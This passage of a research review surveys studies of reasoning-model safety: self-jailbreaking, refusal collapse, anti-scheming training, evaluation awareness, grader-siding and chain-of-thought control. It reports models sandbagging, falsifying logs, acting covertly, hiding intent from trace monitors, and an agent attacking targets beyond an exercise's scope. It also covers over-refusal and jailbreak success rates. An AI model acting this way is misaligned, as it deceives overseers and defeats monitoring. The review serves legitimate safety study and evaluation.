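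The scoring may also create some leaks and escapes. If a trace scores 4 and its answer 3.5, the pair counts as a leak, although the two are almost equally bad. Random scoring errors of this kind would create similar numbers of leaks and escapes, which is the pattern in the two R1-distilled models. They can't explain the imbalance in DeepMath-Zero-7B, which had nearly five times as many leaks as escapes.

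One of the published escapes suggests another reason a trace can look safer than its answer. A user asked GLM-Z1-9B for recipes that could exist in a video game. The trace sorted ideas into categories, including combat items, and the answer then included instructions for real weapons. The answer didn't obviously depart from this plan, but it added harmful detail that the plan was too brief to contain.

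Li and colleagues also tried to prevent these failures by altering the models' internal activity. For each principle, they calculated one average internal state for prompts that had led to safe responses and another for prompts that had led to unsafe ones. When a new prompt put the model's state closer to the unsafe average, they pushed it towards the safe one. On the 2,000 prompts, this reduced MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's harmful traces from 237 to 54 but its harmful answers only from 212 to 161.

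The researchers present this as a success on both counts, but the figures also show a new problem. There were 161 harmful answers and only 54 harmful traces, so at least 107 harmful answers followed a safe trace. That is more than 5% of prompts, whereas MiMo's escape rate in the main test was 0.36%. The treatment removed most of the warning signs from the traces but left three-quarters of the harmful answers, so a monitor that read only traces would have missed most of those answers. This may be because the researchers pushed the model's state only once, before it began to write, and the effect had faded by the time it reached the answer.

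### Inventing a harmless motive

Some models reason their way into complying with requests they should refuse. The bookshop's assistant might note that it must not reveal the ending, suppose that the customer has probably read the novel, though the customer never said so, and then reveal the ending. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) named this behaviour after jailbreaking because the model supplies the excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to write.

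The study tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, including two distilled from R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and three sizes of s1, a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 science problems and puzzles. The models had learned to reason from harmless training data, much of it mathematics or code. Each model received the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT without any jailbreak. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were built from. The judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, so these rates include some weak answers.

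GPT-5 then searched the traces for sentences that excused the request. These appeared in the traces of 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The excuses were that the user meant well, that the request was hypothetical, educational or fictional, that answering could have benefits, or that the law might allow an exception. GPT-5's labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 traces.

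In more than 85% of these cases, the model also acknowledged in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked the models to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. A test of safety knowledge would therefore miss this failure. At least one model, s1.1, had not copied the excuses from its training data, which contained none of the most frequent phrases.

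A filter that looks for harmful content in the trace can miss the failure too, because "perhaps the customer has read it" is a harmless sentence, even though nothing in the request supports it. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether content is harmful from whether the reasoning is sound, and lists six ways in which reasoning can be faulty even if its content is harmless. In one example, a model working on a sum about paper clips takes "half as many" to mean twice as many. Invented motives belong with such faults, so a monitor has to check each step against what the user wrote.

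A small amount of safety data was enough to prevent most of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 used to train s1.1-7B and repeated the training. The ASR on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and for a similar Llama model it fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. Disguised requests from WildJailbreak still succeeded 19.7% of the time on the first model and 24.6% on the second. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples barely lowered these rates, probably because the requests in STAR-1 are not disguised. The retrained model kept its ability in mathematics and science, but Yong and Bach did not test over-refusal, which STAR-1 is known to increase.

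The retrained model still invented harmless motives. About 37% of its safe responses had such an excuse somewhere in the trace, so a model that writes one doesn't always go on to help. Most models also gave many harmful answers without any excuse. Reading traces can therefore reveal self-jailbreaking, but it can't show that the excuse caused the answer. The same limit applies to the changes of stance described earlier.

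### Measuring a signal and changing it

To find causes, researchers have to look inside the network. They can use a linear probe to measure a signal and predict what the model will do, or a causal intervention to change something and see whether the model then behaves differently. A probe, however, can predict refusals from a signal that plays no part in producing them.

Interventions can also mislead. A large change to a model's internal state may alter its answer by damaging the network in general, or by a route that the model never uses on its own. Researchers still have good reason to look beyond the trace. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that several studies have found internal signals to be a more reliable guide to a model's state than its written reasoning.

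Yong and Bach used both approaches on s1.1-7B. They first identified two directions, which are patterns of internal activity. The compliance direction separates helping from refusing, and the perceived-harmfulness direction separates calling a request unsafe from calling it safe. They then measured how far the model's state moved along each direction when the model wrote a sentence excusing the request. For comparison, they had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse.

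| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| With an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was the same in both conditions, so this is a proper intervention on the text. But the outcome is another internal measurement, so the experiment shows that the excuse changes the signals but doesn't show whether it changes the answer.

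In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the model's state towards perceived harmfulness right after the excuse. Without the push, the model gave at least an outline of what the user wanted about 90% of the time. The harder they pushed, the more often it refused, so perceived harmfulness can influence refusal. Together, the two results make the proposed chain from excuse to harmful answer plausible. The direct test would be to replace the excuse, let the model finish, and compare how often it refuses, as Ri and colleagues did for changes of stance.

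### An intention to refuse that collapses before the answer

Another failure may not be visible in the text. The bookshop's assistant could remain inclined to refuse until the last few tokens of its trace, then lose that inclination. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) reports this pattern in several reasoning models that perform poorly on safety tests.

A linear probe trained on 256 examples distinguished refusals from normal answers with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then applied it to every token of the models' responses to harmful requests. In the poorly performing models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning trace, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and dropped sharply at the standard tokens that mark the end of thinking. The safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop there.

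The high score during the trace may reflect recognition of a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. The refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and the normal answers from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful subjects. The level stretch would then show only that the model represented the request as harmful. This reading would also remove an apparent conflict with the probe of Ri and colleagues, which could often predict from the first token whether a model would refuse. They trained their probe on what the models eventually did and scored it on harmful prompts alone. A model could represent a request as harmful throughout the trace and still be heading towards compliance from the start.

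Yin and colleagues then used the probe to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier tokens. They estimated how much each head raised or lowered the refusal score at the point of the drop, and found a few heads that lowered it strongly. When they disabled 3% of the heads, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10%. Two of the R1-distilled models had started at about 31% on JailbreakBench.

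This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows that those heads affect what the model does, but it doesn't establish that they exist to suppress refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the same heads may have other functions, and disabling too many can make the output collapse. The reported results cover harmful prompts, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the altered models would refuse.

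The researchers then chose training data from 40,000 safety examples, picking the 700 on which the refusal score fell furthest between the trace and its end.

| Training data | ASR on JailbreakBench, 8B / 7B model (%) | ASR on WildJailbreak, 8B / 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 |
| 700 examples with the largest drop | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| 5,600 examples chosen by a guard model | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 |
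| All 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |

Repairing most of the damage with 700 examples is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the late drop is the cause. The main comparison does not include 700 randomly chosen examples, and 50 STAR-1 examples had an even larger effect on s1.1-7B without anyone measuring a drop. Perhaps almost any few hundred good examples would be enough.

To detect a late collapse, researchers need to measure the signal at several points, including the final tokens of the trace, and then intervene there. They can miss the collapse if they just read the trace or probe the signal only at the midpoint.

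### Safety weakened by starting to reason

Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that R1-distilled models were much safer with reasoning disabled. Chen and colleagues conclude that generating a trace suppresses a model's ability to make safety decisions.

Their evidence for the suppression is behavioural. They compared answers with reasoning on and off, but did not use a probe to track a safety signal as the model began to reason. The comparison shows that something goes wrong once the model reasons, but the results would look the same if the model invented excuses, if its refusal collapsed at the end, or if the change of format itself altered its behaviour. Yong and Bach, for example, say that models that skip reasoning are safer because they have no chance to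 invent a motive.

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that acts on the model's internal state. They first train a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safe model, which can be the same model with reasoning turned off. They then add a layer, used only during fine-tuning, that has to predict the classifier's verdict from the reasoning model's internal state before the trace begins. This forces the model to represent early on whether it should refuse. They also fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason only about harmless ones.

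An ablation on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B separates the early signal from the rest of the training:

| Version | ASR on StrongREJECT (%) | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuned without the early signal | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the early signal | 5.4 | 18.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was nearly enough for plain harmful requests but did little against disguised ones, where the early signal accounted for most of the improvement. Testing on StrongREJECT alone would have made the extra layer look like a minor refinement. The full method also raised this model's refusal rate on everyday harmless questions from 4.0% to 11.4%, a considerable drawback given that these questions were not designed to sound dangerous.

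The ablation shows that strengthening the early signal helps, but not that a weak early signal was the original fault, because a stronger signal could compensate for a different fault. To test the explanation, researchers could measure the signal just before the trace and at intervals during it, then restore its starting strength partway through and see whether refusals return.

The accounts so far agree that the models have the safety knowledge they need but don't act on it while reasoning, a conclusion Hu and colleagues also draw from other studies. It is still unclear where the knowledge is lost. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers resemble those the model gave before its safety training, which suggests another possibility.

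### How training changes the mechanism of refusal

Where refusal breaks down may depend on how a developer trains it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning used example answers. Reasoning-based fine-tuning used the same kind of examples with an explanation before each decision. The third method, ORPO, is a form of preference optimisation that shows the model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and makes the better one more likely.

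| Model and training | ASR, StrongREJECT (%) | ASR, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-8B* | | | |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Reasoning-based | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| *Gemma-2-9B* | | | |
| Ordinary | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Reasoning-based | 7.9 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 0.0 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| *Qwen3-8B* | | | |
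| Ordinary | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning-based | 4.3 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 3.8 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

Adding explanations reduced needless refusals in every model and made StrongREJECT's attacks less successful, but it gave little or no protection against WildJailbreak's disguised requests. ORPO resisted those requests much better. The paper says that only the training objective varies between methods, which is true of the two kinds of fine-tuning but not of ORPO. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts that apparently all came from the safety dataset. ORPO's advantage may therefore come partly from training on more safety examples.

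To look for the mechanism, the researchers first measured the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in each trained model. In all three families, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along this direction peaked in the middle layers after the first two methods but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-based training. They take this as a sign that learning from explanations spreads refusal more widely.

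Their causal test, activation patching, gives a different result. Researchers copy one component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how much the tendency to refuse changes. In the Llama model trained with explanations, a single block near the end of the network had an effect of 0.90. After ordinary fine-tuning, the most influential component was an attention head that opposed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. A signal can evidently be spread across many layers while the decision depends heavily on one of them. The measurement alone would therefore make the refusals of the model trained with explanations seem harder to disable than they probably are.

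Patching also revealed differences that a standard safety test missed. The reasoning-trained and ORPO versions of Qwen look equally safe on StrongREJECT, at 4.3% and 3.8%. But one late block in the reasoning-trained version worked strongly against refusal, while the most influential late blocks in the ORPO version promoted it. Their WildJailbreak scores, 36.6% and 18.8%, are consistent with the reasoning-trained version's refusals being easier to overcome, but two models are too few to establish the link.

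In the reasoning-trained Gemma, the layers where patching had the largest effects were not the best place to intervene. When the researchers pushed the model towards refusal in those layers, its ASR fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points when they applied the same push in the earlier layers where the signal was strongest. In Llama, a moderate push cut the reasoning-trained version's score on general-knowledge questions from 31.5% to 4.0%. A model this impaired might produce few harmful answers only because it can hardly answer anything, so an intervention that seems to restore safety also needs a test of ordinary ability.

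Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods produces refusals that are at once spread across the network, able to be strengthened without damaging other abilities, and correctable by small edits. They did not test a method that combines explanations with preferences. The smaller differences they report should be treated with caution, because when they ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

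## Tests of covert behaviour and awareness of being tested

In the tests discussed so far, the danger comes from a user who asks for something harmful, and a judge only has to read the reply. When a model works as an agent, the danger can also come from the model itself, which might report work it never did, falsify a log, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities (known as sandbagging).

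A judge can usually tell whether an answer contains instructions for a weapon, but can't tell from a low exam score whether the model lacked the ability or hid it. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, knowing that discovery would prevent its release. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test.

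### Training against covert action

Apollo and OpenAI applied deliberative alignment to o3 and o4-mini, using a specification about honesty rather than harmful content. They counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". They used these as a proxy for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

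The first principle in the specification forbids covert action and strategic deception. Other principles require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. The model must also share its reasoning and intentions with people, apply the principles in unfamiliar situations, and reject any argument that the end justifies breaking them.

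Training used a narrow set of environments in which the model could gain by secretly breaking a rule. The tests were much broader, spanning 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers built independently. They included tests for sabotage and sandbagging in settings from software work to strategic games.

| Model | Covert actions, before → after training (%) | Runs that mention being tested, before → after (%) |
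|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 8.7 → 0.3 | 0.9 → 5.5 |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer in situations unlike those used in training. In conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the second was smaller.

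Some of the remaining failures were serious. The trained models sometimes acted covertly, either without considering the principles at all or despite considering them. In very rare cases, they invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

Before the anti-scheming training, the researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The training largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming found cases where the model broke the principles to pursue it. o4-mini did not try to resist the training, though a more capable model might. In a separate experiment, additional training on skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. The increase was small, but Apollo Research noticed that the model had begun to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions.

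### How much recognising the test could explain

The last column of the table shows the study's central problem. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

The published rates limit how much of the improvement *stated* recognition of a test can explain, provided that both averages cover the same runs. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, its covert-action rate would have been 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9%, still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same worst case gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before training. Some of the improvement therefore remains even under this extreme assumption, but the calculation leaves out any recognition that the models did not write down.

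The researchers edited o3's reasoning traces to test whether awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being evaluated and decreased when they added it. This is causal evidence of an effect, and the true effect could be larger, since inserted text often influences a model less than its own words do. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the thirtyfold reduction came from awareness, and Apollo and OpenAI conclude only that awareness may explain part of it.

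This awareness can also arise without anti-scheming training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied metagaming, which is any reasoning about how a grader or monitor outside the story of the task will respond. They examined a reinforcement learning run that was part of o3's development and included no safety training. During that run, mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6% on the alignment tests.

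In one of their tests, the model is told that scoring above a threshold on a quiz will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to sandbag. In a variant, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment instead. Over the training run, reasoning about being evaluated rose significantly only in the first version. This makes it hard to design a control, because removing the temptation to misbehave may also remove the cue that the model is being tested.

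Nor does awareness always go with good behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint of the run with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training:

| Test | Runs with metagaming (%) | Runs with misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Sandbagging on a quiz | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

On the quiz, both rates rose. A model may recognise a test and guess wrongly what the testers want. It may also misbehave because it guesses that they want it to, a possibility that the title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) raises. o3's apparent success on the log test may mean that it became honest for the right reasons, or only that it stopped writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which.

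### Awareness that a model does not write down

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six open models for unstated awareness of being tested. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness.

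The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were also not reliably the ones on which the model mentioned a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model. This is weak evidence on its own, because mentions were so rare that even a perfect match would give a correlation of at most about 0.4. It is stronger evidence that, in four of the six models, a random direction in the network reached a higher correlation than the probe did.

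These models may detect tests without mentioning them, or the probe may be measuring something else, such as the style of benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal state towards the evaluation side made it mention tests more often, so the signal has some connection to what models write. In either case, counting mentions is a poor way to measure how often a model detects that it is being tested, and the worst-case calculation for o3 and o4-mini is weaker than it looks.

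### With and without a written rule

Comparing o3 before and after anti-scheming training can't separate the effect of the principles from that of practice in the training environments. Researchers would have to train a second model in the same environments, without the principles, to isolate their effect.

It is easier to vary the written rules given to a model after training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares agents in simulated workplaces with and without a written policy on when they must stop and ask for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI had trained Astra to follow this policy, so Astra may already have learned most of what the text would add. Astra's rate was also much lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

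The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger effect on Astra. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In all the traces from the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra considered what was in scope but still often went beyond it, so thinking about an unstated limit was evidently not enough to prevent the attacks. In many traces, Astra also considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know whether this made it more willing to attack.

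### Siding with the grader

Test awareness is one case of a more general problem. In the last stage of deliberative alignment, a grader scores the model's outputs against the rules. As long as the grader applies the rules correctly, a model that has learned to follow them will get the same scores as one that has learned to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model sides with its grader or with OpenAI's leadership when the two want different things. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same task. The first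 copy will be more honest if the model sides with the leadership, and the second will be if it sides with the grader. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

They applied the method to early and late checkpoints from the same o3 run without safety training. In the task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then complete its coding assignment only by breaking that promise.

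| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion (%) | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint thus sided with the grader much more strongly. Its second copy kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it believed this went against what the leadership wanted. Anyone who tested only that copy might have called it honest.

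A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result, as did tests of trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly favoured the grader over users, leadership or European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the split between the two sides changed comparatively little, so the trend is probably not just due to later checkpoints learning better from the documents.

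Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the leadership and one users. The method identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four evaluations it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

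The checkpoints had no safety training, so the study can't show whether deliberative alignment makes a model more or less inclined to side with its grader. Højmark and colleagues do cite the anti-scheming project as preliminary evidence that its training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They did not include OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, among the competing authorities, although that is the most important comparison for a deliberative layer. Researchers could test the same model before and after deliberative alignment, setting the grader's preferences against the written rules.

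### Whether models can control their traces

Much of this evidence comes from reading models' reasoning traces, which are informative only if models don't shape them for the reader. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models could rarely shape their traces on request. When asked to write them in a certain form or to avoid certain words, the models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They had less control when they reasoned for longer or had been trained with more reinforcement learning, and only slightly more when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning.

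GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has made that result out of date. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on them. Grading traces would be risky in any case. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising bad thoughts left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

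The low scores of earlier models may also have understated their ability. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that models often failed at the first word because they nearly always open their traces in the same way. After the researchers helped two open models past this habit, average compliance rose by 34 and 41 percentage points.

A single score for control can be misleading, though. Across 12 models, those that were good at adding material to a trace or changing its style were mostly worse at leaving things out. Skill at leaving things out was often associated with traces that gave a monitor less information, while the other skills were more consistently associated with traces that gave it more. Astra improved on all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested.

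A model that can control its traces doesn't necessarily do so to mislead. But even when nobody asked Astra to hide anything, monitors that read only its traces detected less than they did with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and often omitted the relevant evidence. Most of the gap closed when the traces were longer.

OpenAI also published Apollo's own tests of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the few days available for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

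More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when the researchers excluded every task on which either model's trace showed awareness of a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. However, the monitor relied on the traces, and Astra's tend to reveal less, so some of the difference may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

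## How much a test result can support

OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the replayed tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models misbehaved equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so chance is a poor explanation. Most attack success rates (ASRs) come from far smaller tests, where chance matters a great deal. An ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker had, how often the judge was wrong, and what other protections the system had.

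### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose, as an illustration, that testers make 300 independent attempts on a system and all of them fail. The measured ASR is 0%. If the true chance of success per attempt is *p*, then

chance that all 300 attempts fail = (1 − *p*)^300

This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. A system with a true rate of 1% would therefore pass the test one time in twenty, and a weaker system would pass less often. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out rates above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.)

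Strong claims need a lot of testing. Ruling out an attack success rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes 30,000.

The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the 300 prompts combine 15 disguises with 20 harmful requests, and that success depends entirely on the disguise. The testers have then effectively made 15 attempts, not 300, and the upper limit is 18%. A milder case occurs in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, the study of 18 models. About 15% of its prompts appeared in more than one of its three runs, and the researchers reused the models' stored answers to them. They acknowledge that fully independent runs would probably have varied more.

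### 6% against 10%

Consider an illustrative ablation in which 12 of 200 attacks succeed with deliberation (6%) and 20 of 200 succeed without it (10%). The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.027

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to +9.3 points. If deliberation had no effect, a gap of four points or more in either direction would still appear in about one test in seven. The interval also includes a benefit of nine points, so the test doesn't show that deliberation is useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference, the researchers would need about 720 prompts for each version.

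Evaluators may need fewer prompts if they run the same ones on both versions. The informative prompts are then the ones on which the versions differ. If all 12 attacks that succeed with deliberation also succeed without it, eight attacks succeed only without deliberation and none succeed only with it. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If instead only two attacks succeed against both versions, 18 succeed only without deliberation and 10 only with it, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The success rates are 6% with deliberation and 10% without it in both cases, so a reader who has only those rates can't tell how strong the evidence is.

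Running many comparisons also makes false positives more likely. If researchers compare five pairs of models that don't really differ, each at the 5% level, they have a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The 18-model study did not correct for this because its main claim concerned the pattern across families. A correction would hardly matter for o4-mini, whose loss was far too large to be due to chance. It would matter more for DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model with a clear advantage, because the confidence interval for that advantage included zero in one of the three runs.

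### One try and many tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If every prompt is equally weak, a 1% chance of a harmful answer per try becomes a 63% chance of at least one after 100 tries. The same 1% average could also come from a model that always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred and never to the other 99. Repeating a prompt then gains the attacker nothing. The table shows both cases and one in between, all with illustrative numbers.

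| How the weakness is spread | Prompts that succeed within 1 try (%) | Within 10 tries (%) | Within 100 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 1 | 9.6 | 63.4 |
| One prompt in 10 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| One prompt in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real models fall somewhere between the extremes. In Arena's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of single runs. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, it would have complied with about 95% of them at least once in five runs, but it complied with only 68.3%. Testers can't calculate the rate for many tries from the single-run average, so they can only find it by running each request many times.

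Repeated tries can reverse the result of an ablation. Suppose that a model without deliberation always complies with 10% of harmful prompts and never with the rest, while the same model with deliberation has a 2% chance of complying with each harmful prompt on each try. Deliberation then cuts the ASR from 10% to 2% on a single try but raises it from 10% to 87% over 100 tries. No study described so far has found a reversal this extreme, but a model that writes a new trace on each try can reach a different verdict, and Pathmanathan and Huang's student models often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request.

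Researchers have compared attack methods without allowing for the number of tries each one gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Huang and colleagues on a Llama 2 model, in which a newer method had an attack success rate of 89% and an older one, GCG, had 31%. The newer method sampled 392 responses to each request under different settings and used the most promising one, while GCG produced a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

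Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition can do by itself. They sent harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high level of randomness. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks, also allowing about 50 tries. The best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model, and many stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak's attack success rate over many tries ought to show that the jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request.

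In a related experiment, researchers increased the randomness of the model's responses. The attack success rate (ASR) for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the ASR over 49 responses rose because the weakness was spread across more prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

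### Correcting for the judge's errors

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. Suppose instead that a judge labels 80 of 1,000 answers as harmful, an observed ASR of 8%. In this illustration, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, which is its sensitivity, and clears 95% of safe ones, which is its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

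corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated true rate of harmful answers is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. If 35 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge correctly flags about 32 of them and wrongly flags about 48 of the 965 safe ones. That makes 80 apparent successes, more than half of which are false alarms.

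With this judge, the measured attack success rate would be 5% even for a system that never gave a harmful answer. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above 33%. An imperfect judge therefore inflates the low rates that developers most want to publish.

The corrected figure of 3.5% is less precise than it looks, because testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 100 harmful and 100 safe labelled answers, the interval for the example runs from 0% to 8%. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 1% to 6%. Nearly all of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its error rate on safe answers, since they make up almost the whole test. When the ASR is low, testers should therefore spend most of a limited labelling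 budget on safe answers. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and using the result to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

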